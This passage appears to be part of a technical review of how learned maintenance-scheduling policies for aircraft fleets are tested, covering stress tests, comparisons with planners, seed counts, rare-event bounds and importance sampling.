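| Measure | Rule-based | Flat RL | Smart Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability rate (%) | 92.3 ± 2.1 | 94.5 ± 1.8 | 96.2 ± 0.9 |
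| Mission success rate (%) | 81.6 ± 3.5 | 87.3 ± 2.2 | 92.1 ± 1.3 |
| Sortie success rate (%) | 86.9 ± 2.8 | 90.7 ± 1.9 | 93.5 ± 1.1 |
| Total cost ($000) | 1,150 ± 210 | 1,890 ± 723 | 1,230 ± 109 |
| Cost per unit of mission reward | 2.30 ± 0.03 | 1.22 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.02 |
| Training time (hours) | none | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |

Smart Commander did best on every measure in the table except total cost, where the rule-based policy was cheapest, at $1.15 million against $1.23 million. But the rule-based policy earned less than a third as much mission reward as Smart Commander. Dividing each policy's total cost by its cost per unit of reward gives total rewards of roughly 500,000 for the rule-based policy, 1.55 million for flat RL and 1.64 million for Smart Commander.

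Smart Commander earned only about 6% more than flat RL, so its advantage came mainly from lower spending. It spent $660,000 less on average, but this gap is smaller than one standard deviation of flat RL's cost between seeds.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The standard deviation of Flat RL's total cost is 38% of the average, but the standard deviation of its cost per unit of reward is less than 2% of the average. Both can be true only if mission rewards rose and fell almost exactly in step with costs. Another measure adds the cost of parts ordered beyond storage capacity to the total cost, then divides by the reward. It therefore cannot be lower than the cost per unit of reward, yet Smart Commander's value is 0.05, compared with a cost per unit of reward of 0.75. The 0.05 would make sense if the measure counted only the excess orders. These problems don't reverse the ranking,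 but they are a reason for caution about a difference as small as 3.2%.

It is also unclear why Smart Commander did better. Si and colleagues describe each comparison policy in a single phrase and do not give the rule-based policy's rules. They do not say whether flat RL was also trained gradually and reused stored decisions in the same way. They promise ablation studies, which remove one feature at a time to measure its effect, but report none. The gain could therefore come from the division into four networks, the training methods or more careful tuning.

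### What does the 3.2% measure?

In the stress test, Si and colleagues varied only ε, from 0.5 to 2.0. They plot the results for all three policies and describe Smart Commander as stable throughout, while the other two do much worse when ε is below 1. In the text, they report numerical losses only for doubled failure rates, 3.2% for Smart Commander and 12.8% for flat RL. They give no number for the rule-based policy and no interval around the other two.

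The table shows what the two losses would mean for each measure, assuming that they are relative changes from the original results.

| If the loss refers to | Smart Commander | Flat RL |
|---|---|---|
| Availability rate | 96.2% → 93.1% | 94.5% → 82.4% |
| Mission success rate | 92.1% → 89.2% | 87.3% → 76.1% |
| Sortie success rate | 93.5% → 90.5% | 90.7% → 79.1% |
| Total cost ($000) | 1,230 → 1,269 | 1,890 → 2,132 |
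| Cost per unit of mission reward | 0.75 → 0.77 | 1.22 → 1.38 |

These would be very different findings. A $39,000 rise in total cost is well within the variation between seeds, so it could be chance. A fall in availability to 93.1% would mean the share of the fleet out of service had almost doubled, from 3.8% to 6.9%.

Mission success rate may understate the effect of component failures in this simulator. If a five-aircraft mission needed all five sorties to succeed, and sorties failed independently, a 93.5% sortie success rate would produce a mission success rate of about 71%. The reported rate is 92.1%, so missions can probably succeed even when a sortie fails. In that case, many extra component failures would not cause a mission to fail.

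The other open question is whether Si and colleagues froze the policies or retrained them at each ε. They present the result as evidence of "generalization", which suggests frozen policies, but training took only minutes, so they could easily have retrained the policies each time. Either way, the figure is a performance loss, not regret.

### Ten times as many components

In a separate test, Si and colleagues multiplied the number of components per aircraft by 2, 5 and 10. Smart Commander's mission success rate stayed above 85%, compared with 92.1% in the standard scenario, while both comparison policies did much worse. Si and colleagues almost certainly trained new policies for this test. More components mean more inputs and more kinds of parts to order, so a network built for five components per aircraft would not fit aircraft with 50.

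This result is better evidence that the four networks can handle a larger decision problem than that they can manage an unreliable fleet, because it does not establish that there were ten times as many failures. If all 50 components kept their original MFHBF, each aircraft would have a failure about every 3.6 flight hours, and even the shortest sortie, at two hours, would have a 42% chance of a failure. That is hard to reconcile with a mission success rate above 85%, so either the added components failed less often or most failures did not stop a mission.

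### How busy were the repair bays?

The component table allows a rough estimate of how much repair work the base could handle. Assume that each aircraft has one component of each type, that components fail at the rates given by their MFHBF, and that each failure fills one bay for its average repair time. Dividing repair time by MFHBF for avionics, flight controls, power, structure and mechatronics, in that order, gives the repair work created by each flight hour:

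$$\frac{24}{120} + \frac{24}{300} + \frac{120}{250} + \frac{60}{500} + \frac{36}{100} = 1.24 \text{ bay-hours}$$

Six bays provide 4,320 bay-hours in 720 hours, enough to support about 3,480 flight hours, or 290 per aircraft. At ε = 0.5, each flight hour creates 2.48 bay-hours of work, so the same bays can support only about 1,740 flight hours, or 145 per aircraft.

How close the fleet came to this limit depends on how much it flew, and Si and colleagues do not publish how often missions arrive. Real fighters usually fly far less than the 145 hours per aircraft that the simulated bays could support in 30 days, even with doubled failure rates. The later-generation F-16C/D flew an average of 161 hours in its entire 35th year of service, according to the Congressional Budget Office's 2026 study *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*.

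Failures come at random, so queues form before the bays reach their limit. The next table gives estimates of how many failed aircraft would wait for a bay. They come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that repair times vary widely and that the fleet keeps flying at the same pace.

| Flying per aircraft | Average bays needed, ε = 1 | Average bays needed, ε = 0.5 | Failures that wait, ε = 1 | Failures that wait, ε = 0.5 |
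|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 hours a year | 0.3 | 0.5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 hours a day | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 hours a day | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5% | 57% |
| 5 hours a day | 3.1 | 6.2 | 11% | the queue keeps growing |

Doubling the failure rates has almost no effect on waiting if the aircraft fly as much as the F-16 does, but it raises the average wait from about 35 minutes to about a day if they fly four hours a day. The policy could therefore look robust or fragile depending on the mission rate, which Si and colleagues do not report.

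The reported availability of 96.2% suggests that the fleet flew little. On average, 0.46 of the 12 aircraft were out of service, so the six bays held no more than that if aircraft under repair count as unavailable. Under the same assumptions, the fleet flew at most about 265 hours in the month, or 44 minutes per aircraft per day. At that pace, doubled failure rates would still fill less than one bay on average.

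If repair bays are free and the aircraft fly as much as before, doubling the failure rates should roughly double the share of the fleet under repair. Smart Commander's availability would then fall from 96.2% to 92.4%, a relative loss of 4.0%. If the reported loss of 3.2% refers to availability, it is close to this estimate and shows little more than that the base had room for the extra repairs. The same calculation gives a loss of 5.8% for flat RL. If its reported loss of 12.8% also refers to availability, it would point to a real weakness, such as running out of parts.

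This estimate is rough, because the simulator may let aircraft fly with some failed parts, and the unexplained failure probabilities may add repairs. But light flying would also mean few failures in each run, about seven at the original rates. One power-system repair keeps an aircraft in a bay for five days, which lowers the fleet's monthly availability by 1.4 percentage points. Two or three such repairs would account for the whole 3.2%, so a large effect from chance is difficult to rule out with only five seeds.

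### What the test left unchanged

Si and colleagues did not vary repair times, warning times or mission demand along with the failure rates. Longer repairs would have made the test much harder. If repair times had doubled too, each flight hour would have created 4.96 bay-hours of work, and the bays could have supported only about 870 flight hours in the month, a quarter of the original limit.

Spare parts may matter more than bays. The simulator includes stocks, suppliers and delivery times, but the published parameters omit the starting stock and delivery times, so it is unclear whether parts ever ran short. Parts do run short in the F-35 fleet, and GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) attributes this partly to underestimating how many spares the full fleet would need. CBO gives an availability rate of 54% for 35-year-old F-16s, and the F-35's mission capable rate is 44%. These measures are defined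 differently from the simulator's, but a fleet with 96% availability has far more room for extra failures than these fleets do.

A 30-day run is also too short to show much of the effect of ageing. At the flying rate estimated above, each aircraft would fly about 22 hours in a run, while its components average 100 to 500 flight hours between failures. If a policy neglects preventive work, the run could end before the consequences appear, unless the aircraft start with worn parts.

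None of the measures counts unsafe flights. The Flight Commander loses double a mission's value when the mission fails, whether the aircraft crashed or returned early with a minor fault. A policy could therefore keep its mission success rate high while sending out aircraft with known faults.

Si and colleagues acknowledge the gap between simulation and reality, and call for more detailed physical models and field trials. Their proposed future work includes handling incomplete information about the fleet's condition, adapting to changing missions during operation, sharing resources between fleets, and working with human planners. For safety-critical use, they want the system to estimate its own uncertainty and account for risk in its decisions.

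## What do tests of other learned maintenance policies show?

Si and colleagues changed the failure rates when they tested Smart Commander, but most researchers test a maintenance policy in the simulator that trained it, with the same failure rates. They then compare its score with that of a simple rule or a mathematical planner. This can show that the policy makes good schedules, but not how it would perform if conditions changed. Two useful exceptions are Wang and Gombolay's test of frozen policies on larger fleets and a computing benchmark that ran frozen policies under changed demand.

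### A frozen policy on larger fleets

Wang and Gombolay trained HetGPO, a network that assigns maintenance crews to aircraft, on simulated fleets of 16 to 24 fixed-wing aircraft and 8 to 12 helicopters, with six to eight crews. They then ran it without retraining on fleets about two and four times as large. The network can handle different fleet sizes because it represents the fleet as a graph with one node per aircraft and per crew, and applies the same weights to every node of a given type, so a larger fleet adds nodes but no new weights.

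Each score is profit relative to that of a fleet that never has a failure. The best version of HetGPO scored 0.695 on the small fleets, 0.697 on the medium ones and 0.695 on the largest. Its advantage over a scheduler that repairs aircraft only after they break fell from 29.1% to 27.5%, but only because that scheduler did slightly better on larger fleets. The score of a simpler version, which learned to make one assignment per simulated hour, fell 2.1%, from 0.680 to 0.666.

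HetGPO also beat a rule that ranks aircraft by their true probability of failure, by 4% on the small fleets and 6% on the largest, even though the network never receives those probabilities. But the rule does not look ahead, so the result does not show that HetGPO would beat a planner that does.

The larger fleets also had the same ratio of aircraft to crews, about 4.3 to one, and a large pool of crews copes better with random peaks in work than a small one. Doubling the aircraft without adding crews would have been a much harder test. Wang and Gombolay report no change in how failures occurred.

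### Gains measured under the training conditions

*Aircraft fleet readiness optimisation using reinforcement learning* (Vos, Peng and Wang, 2023) compared a Q-learning policy for two aircraft with three established rules. All three rules send an aircraft to maintenance when its crack damage passes level 8 out of 10. The first assigns missions at random, while the other two try to spread wear evenly between the aircraft, using either the measured cracks or the stress of the missions flown. Over 10,000 simulated episodes, the learned policy earned 10% more reward than the first rule and 4% more than the rule based on measured cracks. Spreading wear according to measured cracks was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the 10% gain.

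The starting cracks varied between episodes over the same range as in training, and nothing else changed. A change in loads could have had a large effect, because crack growth in this model rises with the 2.9th power of stress, so stresses 27% higher would double the growth rate. The harder of the two missions already causes about 2.7 times as much crack damage as the easier one.

In their later journal article, Vos and colleagues tested three fleet sizes, and their learned policies again beat traditional strategies. But a Q-table works for only one fleet size, so each fleet needed its own policy.

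Lee and Mitici trained a policy to decide when to replace a turbofan engine. Every 30 flights, the policy receives the estimated probabilities that the engine will fail within one flight, two flights and so on up to 30. It then either schedules a replacement or waits for the next forecast. The engine data come from a NASA simulation. The table shows average results over 3,000 flights.

| Strategy | Unexpected failures | Total replacements |
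|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.62 | 14.89 |
| Replace at the average predicted life | 10.87 | 14.00 |
| Run every engine until it fails | 13.99 | 13.99 |

The second strategy is a weak baseline. It leaves no margin for forecast error, as a human planner would, and 78% of its replacements came too late. Lee and Mitici use three example engines to argue that no single probability threshold suits every engine, but they do not test a tuned threshold on the whole set. Their results show that using the uncertainty in a forecast helps, but they do not show how much of the gain requires a learned policy.

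The reported cost saving of 29.3% over the second strategy is less certain than the failure counts. At the stated prices, a planned replacement costs at most 1 unit and an unexpected one costs 2. The learned policy's replacements should therefore have cost no more than 15.5 units, but the reported total is 17.84. At those prices, the learned policy would still cost less than the other two strategies.

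Lee and Mitici used half of the 260 engines to train the forecasts and the other half both to train and to evaluate the policy, so nothing changed between training and evaluation. Another set in the NASA data includes a second type of fault and would have been a harder test. Their forecasting method had a typical error of 17.7 flights on that set, compared with 14.5 on the one they used for the policy.

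Such a test would matter because the policy replaces engines shortly before they would fail. They had an average of 12.8 flights left when replaced, and 82% had fewer than 20. If faster wear made the forecasts 20 flights too long, and the policy therefore replaced each engine 20 flights later, more than four in five engines would fail before they were replaced.

### What happens when failure forecasts are poor?

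Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Condition-Based Maintenance scheduling of an aircraft fleet under partial observability*, provide more direct evidence on forecast errors. Partial observability means that the scheduler has only an uncertain forecast of a component's health. In the first stage of their system, a planning algorithm simulates possible futures for each monitored component and recommends a maintenance date. In the second stage, a deep Q-network, the only learned part of the system, assigns hangar slots to aircraft.

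The test covered 34 wide-body aircraft from a European airline, with 1,517 real tasks over four months and 250 simulated tasks for monitored components. The components fell into four groups by forecast accuracy, with average errors from 8 to 37 flights, or about two to nine days at four flights a day.

The system completed 241 of the 250 simulated tasks on time. Most of the nine late tasks came from the group of components with the least accurate forecasts, which contained only about a quarter of the components. This group also accounted for 58% of the schedule changes caused by monitored components.

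Poor forecasts therefore led to missed tasks and disruption, but this did not test distribution shift, because the planning stage already allowed for how often each group's forecasts were wrong. A component close to failure looked healthy 14% of the time in the most accurate group and 39% of the time in the least accurate. A stress test would have the planner allow for the 14% rate and then give it forecasts with the 39% rate.

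The learned stage did add some protection against late tasks. With the planning stage alone, 33 of the 250 tasks were late. The Q-network combined tasks in shared hangar visits, which meant doing many of them earlier. This reduced the late tasks to nine, but the average share of component life used fell from 90% to 71%.

For the 1,517 real tasks alone, the network's schedule was compared with the airline's actual schedule. Neither had a late task, but the network's used 4% less ground time and had 22 last-minute changes instead of 43. The airline's schedule is a more realistic baseline than a simple rule, though the airline's planners may have faced constraints that the simulation omits.

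The reported 46.2% cost saving is measured against a much weaker baseline, which is letting every monitored component fail. At the assumed prices of 10,000 for a planned replacement and 25,000 for a failure, perfect timing would have saved 60%. Neither figure includes the cost of installing and certifying sensors.

### Learned scheduling against integer programming

*A Comparative Study of Optimization Models for Condition-Based Maintenance Scheduling* (Tseremoglou, van Kessel and Santos, 2023) replaced the learned stage of this system with an integer program, a planner that searches for the schedule with the lowest total penalty among those that satisfy a list of constraints. The study compared the two on airline data for three fleets, again with simulated forecasts. Each cell gives the planner's result first and the network's second.

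| Measure | 15 aircraft | 26 aircraft | 40 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late tasks | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 4 |
| Ground time (hours) | 1,972 / 2,100 | 2,236 / 2,339 | 5,333 / 5,445 |
| Schedule changes | 6 / 12 | 10 / 17 | 11 / 20 |
| Life used, monitored components | 38% / 73% | 42% / 71% | 41% / 74% |
| Computing time per day planned (seconds) | 14 / 6 | 16 / 6 | 25 / 7 |

The planner needed less ground time and made far fewer schedule changes, but the network used much more of each monitored component's life. The difference in component life probably comes from the objectives rather than from learning. The planner's objective gives ground time a weight of 100,000 and the timing of a monitored component's replacement a weight of at most 1, so using more of a component's life barely improved the objective value. In the network's reward, as Tseremoglou and Santos describe it, the corresponding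 weights are 100,000 and 50,000.

The network was faster, but the planner finished in under half a minute, which is quick enough for a schedule that changes once a day. A planner does not automatically rule out bad outcomes, however. This one penalized lateness very heavily but did not forbid it. In the largest fleet, it left two preventive or corrective tasks overdue, while the network left none. Such overdue tasks would make an aircraft unavailable for flight.

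Tseremoglou and colleagues varied fleet size across three fleets but do not say whether they used the same trained network for all of them, so this may not have been a test of a frozen policy. They could have done so, because the network processes only the ten most urgent aircraft at a time. They list performance under different forecast errors as future work.

### When failure has a price

A planner can rule out any schedule predicted to include a failure, whereas standard RL only penalizes failures. Lee and colleagues tested the effects of this difference on six machine bearings. Their planner searches 20 steps ahead for the lowest-cost plan without a predicted failure, carries out the first action and then plans again. They compared it with two RL algorithms, DQN and PPO, at five failure penalties. Servicing a bearing costs 25, and running a working bearing costs 1 per step.

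The table gives total costs over 8,000 steps, with the average number of failures in brackets. The second column is calculated from the recorded bearing lives, for a policy that never services anything.

| Failure penalty | Doing nothing | Planner | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 8,134 (6.0) | 15,918 (5.2) |
| 500 | 10,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 32,973 (3.4) |
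| 1,000 | 13,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 25,330 (5.1) |
| 5,000 | 37,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 47,427 (2.6) |
| 10,000 | 67,534 (6) | 49,176 (0) | 66,856 (5.7) | 54,780 (1.2) |

No bearings failed under the planner at any penalty. With DQN, all six bearings failed at every penalty up to 5,000, and the costs exactly matched those of doing nothing.

Lee and colleagues offer discounting as a plausible but unproven explanation. The failures lie hundreds of steps ahead, so their penalties are heavily discounted. Discounting cannot be the whole explanation, because a policy can wait to act until a failure is a few steps away, when the penalty is barely discounted.

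The cost formula is a simpler possible explanation. A working bearing costs 1 per step and earns nothing, while a failed one incurs a single penalty and then costs nothing. Keeping all six running for 8,000 steps costs 48,000 before any maintenance, so letting them all fail is the cheapest option unless the penalty exceeds about 5,200. Lee and colleagues also kept whichever version of each network had the lowest total cost in trial runs, which favoured doing nothing. The RL policies cost more than the planner only at a penalty of 10,000, where DQN cost 36% more and PPO 11% more.

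A fleet policy could go wrong in the same way if its reward contains only costs, as two of Smart Commander's four rewards do.

The study also included a threshold rule, which had no failures but cost 231,336, almost five times as much as the planner. The cost formula implies that the rule serviced a bearing 7,639 times in 8,000 steps, while the planner did so 49 times. A rule that serviced each bearing when 25% of its life remained would need only about 65 services and would cost less than 1% more than the planner. The planner's large advantage is therefore probably due to how the threshold rule was set up.

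Lee and colleagues trained new policies for each penalty, so this was not a frozen-policy test either. Every method also received the true remaining life of each bearing. A planner that relied on forecasts could avoid only the failures they predicted. If it looked 20 steps ahead, it could miss a failure when a forecast was more than 20 steps too long. As Lee and colleagues point out, the planner had no failures because of the constraint they gave it, so this result does not show that planning is better than RL in general. A fair comparison would give both methods the same objective.

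### Changed demand: evidence from computing

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests frozen policies under changed demand, but for computer servers rather than aircraft. The policies add or remove copies of an online service as traffic changes. Too few copies make the service slow or unreliable, which counts as a violation, while too many waste money. The baseline is a standard rule for keeping processors 70% busy.

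Each policy trained on traffic that wandered randomly between 30 and 250 requests a minute, then ran on five other patterns without retraining. The table gives average violations for PPO and the rule, and PPO's standard deviations over five training runs.

| Traffic | PPO | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk (used in training) | 12.6 ± 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Constant, regular cycle or steady rise | 0 | 0 |
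| Random bursts | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 30.0 |
| Sudden threefold spike | 19.1 ± 17.8 | 15.0 |

PPO had no violations on the three smooth patterns, which all stayed within the range of its training traffic. The spike also stayed within that range but did cause violations, so sudden changes seem to matter as well as high demand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO fails to extrapolate to bursts and spikes. But PPO averaged 12.6 violations even on its training traffic, and the increases to 13.7 and 19.1 are small compared with the variation between training runs. They also did not train a policy specifically for bursts or spikes, so nobody can calculate the regret.

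Compared with the rule, PPO had 54% fewer violations on bursts but cost 24% more, and the rule was cheaper on all six patterns. The extra cost may be worth paying where a violation is expensive. The violation counts are useful only for comparing policies, because Zhang and colleagues' definition allows at most one violation per decision step, or 240 per run, yet they report up to 989 for one algorithm.

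In the benchmark, an algorithm called DDPG always settled on running a single copy of the service, which amounts to doing nothing. As a result, it was the cheapest method but had hundreds of violations on most patterns.

A surge in flying would probably be harder to handle than a surge in web traffic. The server policies can add capacity every 15 seconds, while an air base may wait weeks for a part and cannot quickly build another repair bay. The benchmark results are a reason to test sudden surges as well as higher average demand, but they cannot be used to predict the loss for a fleet.

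### Learned policies and planners compared

| Consideration | Case for a learned policy | Case for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | After training, Lee and colleagues' networks completed 8,000 decisions in about 10 seconds | Their planner took 90 minutes, but that is only 0.7 seconds per decision |
| Scale | HetGPO kept its score on fleets four times as large | The integer program handled 40 aircraft in 25 seconds, though search times can grow steeply with fleet size |
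| Uncertainty | A policy can learn from simulated failures without receiving their probabilities | A planner can also use uncertain forecasts, as in the first stage of Tseremoglou and Santos' system |
| Safety limits | The reward can make failures expensive, but some may remain | Constraints can forbid every failure that the forecasts predict |
| New failure rates | The policy may cope without being told, but this needs testing | An engineer can enter the new rates and run the planner again, once someone has noticed the change |

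Speed is a weak reason to choose a learned policy for a schedule that changes once a day. It matters more when a planner has to compare thousands of possible futures, or when the fleet is much larger than 40 aircraft. Handling uncertainty is a stronger reason, but HetGPO and the engine policy have not yet been compared with a planner that uses the same forecasts and objective. Learned policies and planners can also be combined. Tseremoglou and Santos use a planner for individual components and a network for the hangar schedule.

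### Which changes have researchers tested?

The table brings together the evidence on five kinds of change. Only the tests of server demand and fleet size clearly used frozen policies.

| Change | Who tested it | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Si and colleagues | 3.2% loss when rates doubled | They do not say which measure fell or whether they retrained the policy |
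| Wear | None of these studies | No figure | Vos and colleagues varied the starting cracks, but only over the training range |
| Prognostic error | Tseremoglou and Santos, in part | 9 of 250 tasks late, mostly where forecasts were least accurate | The planning stage already allowed for the errors |
| Demand | Zhang and colleagues, for servers | From 12.6 violations in training to 13.7 on bursts and 19.1 on a spike | No aircraft, repair bays or spare parts |
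| Fleet size | Wang and Gombolay | No loss for the best version and 2.1% for a simpler one, at four times the size | The number of aircraft per crew stayed the same |

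## How much testing would support a reliability claim?

A simulated score can mislead for three reasons. Training is partly random, so a second training run would produce a different policy with a different score. The test scenarios are also random, and the ones sampled may have been unusually easy. Finally, the simulator may misrepresent how parts fail or how long repairs take. Running more simulated hours reduces only the error from the random choice of scenarios.

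To separate the first two errors, a tester can train several policies and run each one on many scenarios. Suppose there are *k* policies with *m* simulated months each. Let σ_T be the standard deviation between policies and σ_S the standard deviation between months. The standard error of the overall average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{km}}$$

If σ_T is 1 percentage point and σ_S is 3, testing five policies for 100 months each gives a standard error of 0.47 points. Running each policy for 10,000 months takes a hundred times as much computing and lowers the error only to 0.45 points. Training 20 policies and running each for 25 months still totals 500 months, but lowers the error to 0.26 points. The formula leaves out simulator error because it would affect all the runs.

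How much each error matters depends on the claim. An operator installs one trained network, so a claim about that network needs many scenarios but no additional training runs. A claim that the training method reliably produces good policies needs many training runs, as does a plan to retrain the policy whenever failure rates change.

### How many training runs?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard 95% interval for the average score over *n* seeds, or separate training runs:

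$$\bar{X} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation between seeds, and *t* is a multiplier that allows for the small sample. With five seeds, *t* is 2.78, so the interval is the average plus or minus 1.24 standard deviations. Smart Commander's mission success rate of 92.1 ± 1.3 becomes 90.5 to 93.7, and flat RL's 87.3 ± 2.2 becomes 84.6 to 90.0. These intervals do not overlap, so Smart Commander's lead at the original failure rates is unlikely to be luck.

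The interval is for the average score over training runs, and a single new policy's score could easily fall outside it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for one more Smart Commander policy is about 88 to 96.

The published spread probably reflects differences in both training and scenarios. The rule-based policy needs no training, yet Si and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.5 points for its mission success rate, larger than for either learned policy. That spread presumably comes from the scenarios, and longer test runs would have reduced it with little extra effort.

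A standard deviation estimated from five seeds is also unreliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree.

The formula also works badly when scores are skewed. The server-scaling policies that Zhang and colleagues tested had 12.6 ± 12.8 violations over five runs, which gives an interval from −3.3 to 28.5, even though a count cannot be negative. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores and measures how much their average varies, but it cannot account for outcomes that did not occur in those five runs.

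These problems have affected published rankings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues accounted for statistical uncertainty and found that several widely cited improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed.

A tester can calculate in advance how many seeds a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy or condition needs about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on RL, applies this formula to a standard deviation of 5 points and finds that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, while detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

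The number of seeds needed to test Smart Commander's 3.2% loss depends on which measure got worse. If it was total cost, cost rose by about $39,000, compared with a standard deviation of $109,000, and the test needed about 120 seeds at each failure rate. If it was availability, availability fell by 3.1 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.9, and five seeds were probably enough, as long as the spread did not grow when failures doubled. At seven minutes each, 120 training runs would have taken 14 hours.

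### Why use the same scenarios for both policies?

Testing two policies on the same scenarios makes the comparison fair and narrows the confidence interval on the difference between their scores. Suppose policy A keeps 95% of the fleet available in an easy month and 85% in a hard one, while policy B keeps 93% and 83% available. Each policy's score varies by 10 percentage points, but A leads by 2 points in both months.

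More generally, the standard deviation of the difference between two policies' scores is

$$s_D = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their scores. It is near zero when the policies run on separate scenarios and positive when the same months are hard for both. With the standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.2 from Smart Commander and flat RL, a correlation of 0.8 would reduce s_D from 2.6 to 1.4. Separate scenarios would need more than three times as many runs to match that precision.

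The tester has to calculate the interval from the paired differences, because two separate intervals do not account for the correlation. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this for variants of an RL method. Each variant has 50 training runs that start from the same 50 random states, and the paper reports the average of the 50 differences.

Pairing narrows the interval on a frozen policy's performance loss in the same way, but it does not show how a different training run would have turned out.

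### Outcomes too rare to count

A test with no accidents can only put an upper limit on the accident rate. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of an accident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three, an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

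Civil aviation guidance sets a lower acceptable probability for failures with more severe effects, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains. The strictest target, for the most severe effects, is usually one failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating a rate below that takes about three billion flight hours without a failure, or 4.7 billion if one failure occurs.

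Most events that a maintenance policy affects are much more common. The table shows how much testing would produce 100 events, enough to estimate a rate with a standard error of about 10%. The last row, included for comparison, comes from *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of how engineers developed and tested these systems.

| Outcome | Approximate rate | Testing for 100 events |
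|---|---|---|
| Critical failure on an F-35A, early 2023 | 1 per 10.5 flight hours | 1,050 flight hours |
| Component failure in Smart Commander's simulator | 1 per 36 flight hours | 3,600 flight hours |
| Late task in Tseremoglou and Santos' system | 9 per 250 tasks | 2,800 tasks |
| Mid-air collision involving a jet transport | 1 per 640 million flight hours | 64 billion flight hours |

Testers can therefore directly measure availability, missed missions, late tasks, queues for repair bays and ordinary component failures. A batch defect that grounds half the fleet is rarer, but testers can still estimate its effects in a simulator by assuming a rate for the defect. The loss of an aircraft after a deferred repair is so rare that counting such losses becomes impractical.

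Counting would not be feasible with a real fleet. Twelve fighters that each fly 161 hours a year, like the older F-16s, would need about 1.5 million years to accumulate three billion hours. A simulator could reach that total. Smart Commander's simulator ran 500 simulated months in about seven minutes, including training. At that speed and the estimated maximum of 265 flight hours a month, three billion hours would take about four months on one computer, or a day on 110 computers.

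But the result would be weak evidence, because that simulator doesn't model accidents. Even if its developers added them, an accident-free run would support a one-in-a-billion claim only if the accident model were accurate to that level, and no operator has the data to check that. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes such ultra-high reliability as unachievable through testing alone.

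The rule of three also assumes that the policy stays the same and that the trials are independent. Retraining changes the policy, so the trial count starts again from zero. Choosing the best of several policies after seeing their results makes the bound too optimistic. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns similarly about setting a classifier's threshold after the test.

Collision-avoidance engineers reduce the testing needed by counting a more common event that precedes accidents. They simulate near misses, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and separately estimate that fewer than one in ten would be a collision. A maintenance tester could use the fleet simulator to count flights made with a part beyond its safe limit, then multiply that count by an engineering estimate, made outside the simulator, of the chance that such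 a flight ends in an accident.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. It has four steps:

1. Write down the normal probability *p* of each random scenario.
2. Choose a second distribution, *q*, under which the dangerous scenarios occur more often.
3. Run the policy on scenarios drawn from *q*.
4. Count each failure as p/q instead of 1, and divide the total by the number of runs.

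Suppose a shared defect has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing in the fleet's engines each month. The tester raises that chance to 1 in 2 and simulates 1,000 months. The defect appears in about 500 of them, and 100 of those end with most of the fleet grounded. To correct for the raised chance, each grounding is weighted by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated probability of such a grounding is therefore 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000 a month. Ordinary simulation would need about five million months to produce 100 such groundings.

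The estimate is unbiased if *q* gives some chance to every scenario that could cause a failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested a method that learns *q* on a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance system with a failure probability of 2.23 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation should produce about one failure in 50,000 runs, and its estimates were wrong by 54% on average. The learned *q* reduced the average error to 18%. For an F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground, the error fell from 74% to 9%.

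A poor choice of *q* can give a badly wrong estimate without any visible sign of error. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) compared four versions of the method on an F-16 that could fail by stalling or by hitting the ground. Two versions found only the stalls and underestimated the failure probability by more than 99%. Their estimates hardly varied over 50 trials, so repeating the test would have made the wrong answer look reliable. The best version's estimates were still 49% too low on average.

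*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) aims for a firmer guarantee. It proposes an estimator whose error is bounded, at a stated confidence level, for a finite number of samples, but the bound applies only to the simulated system.

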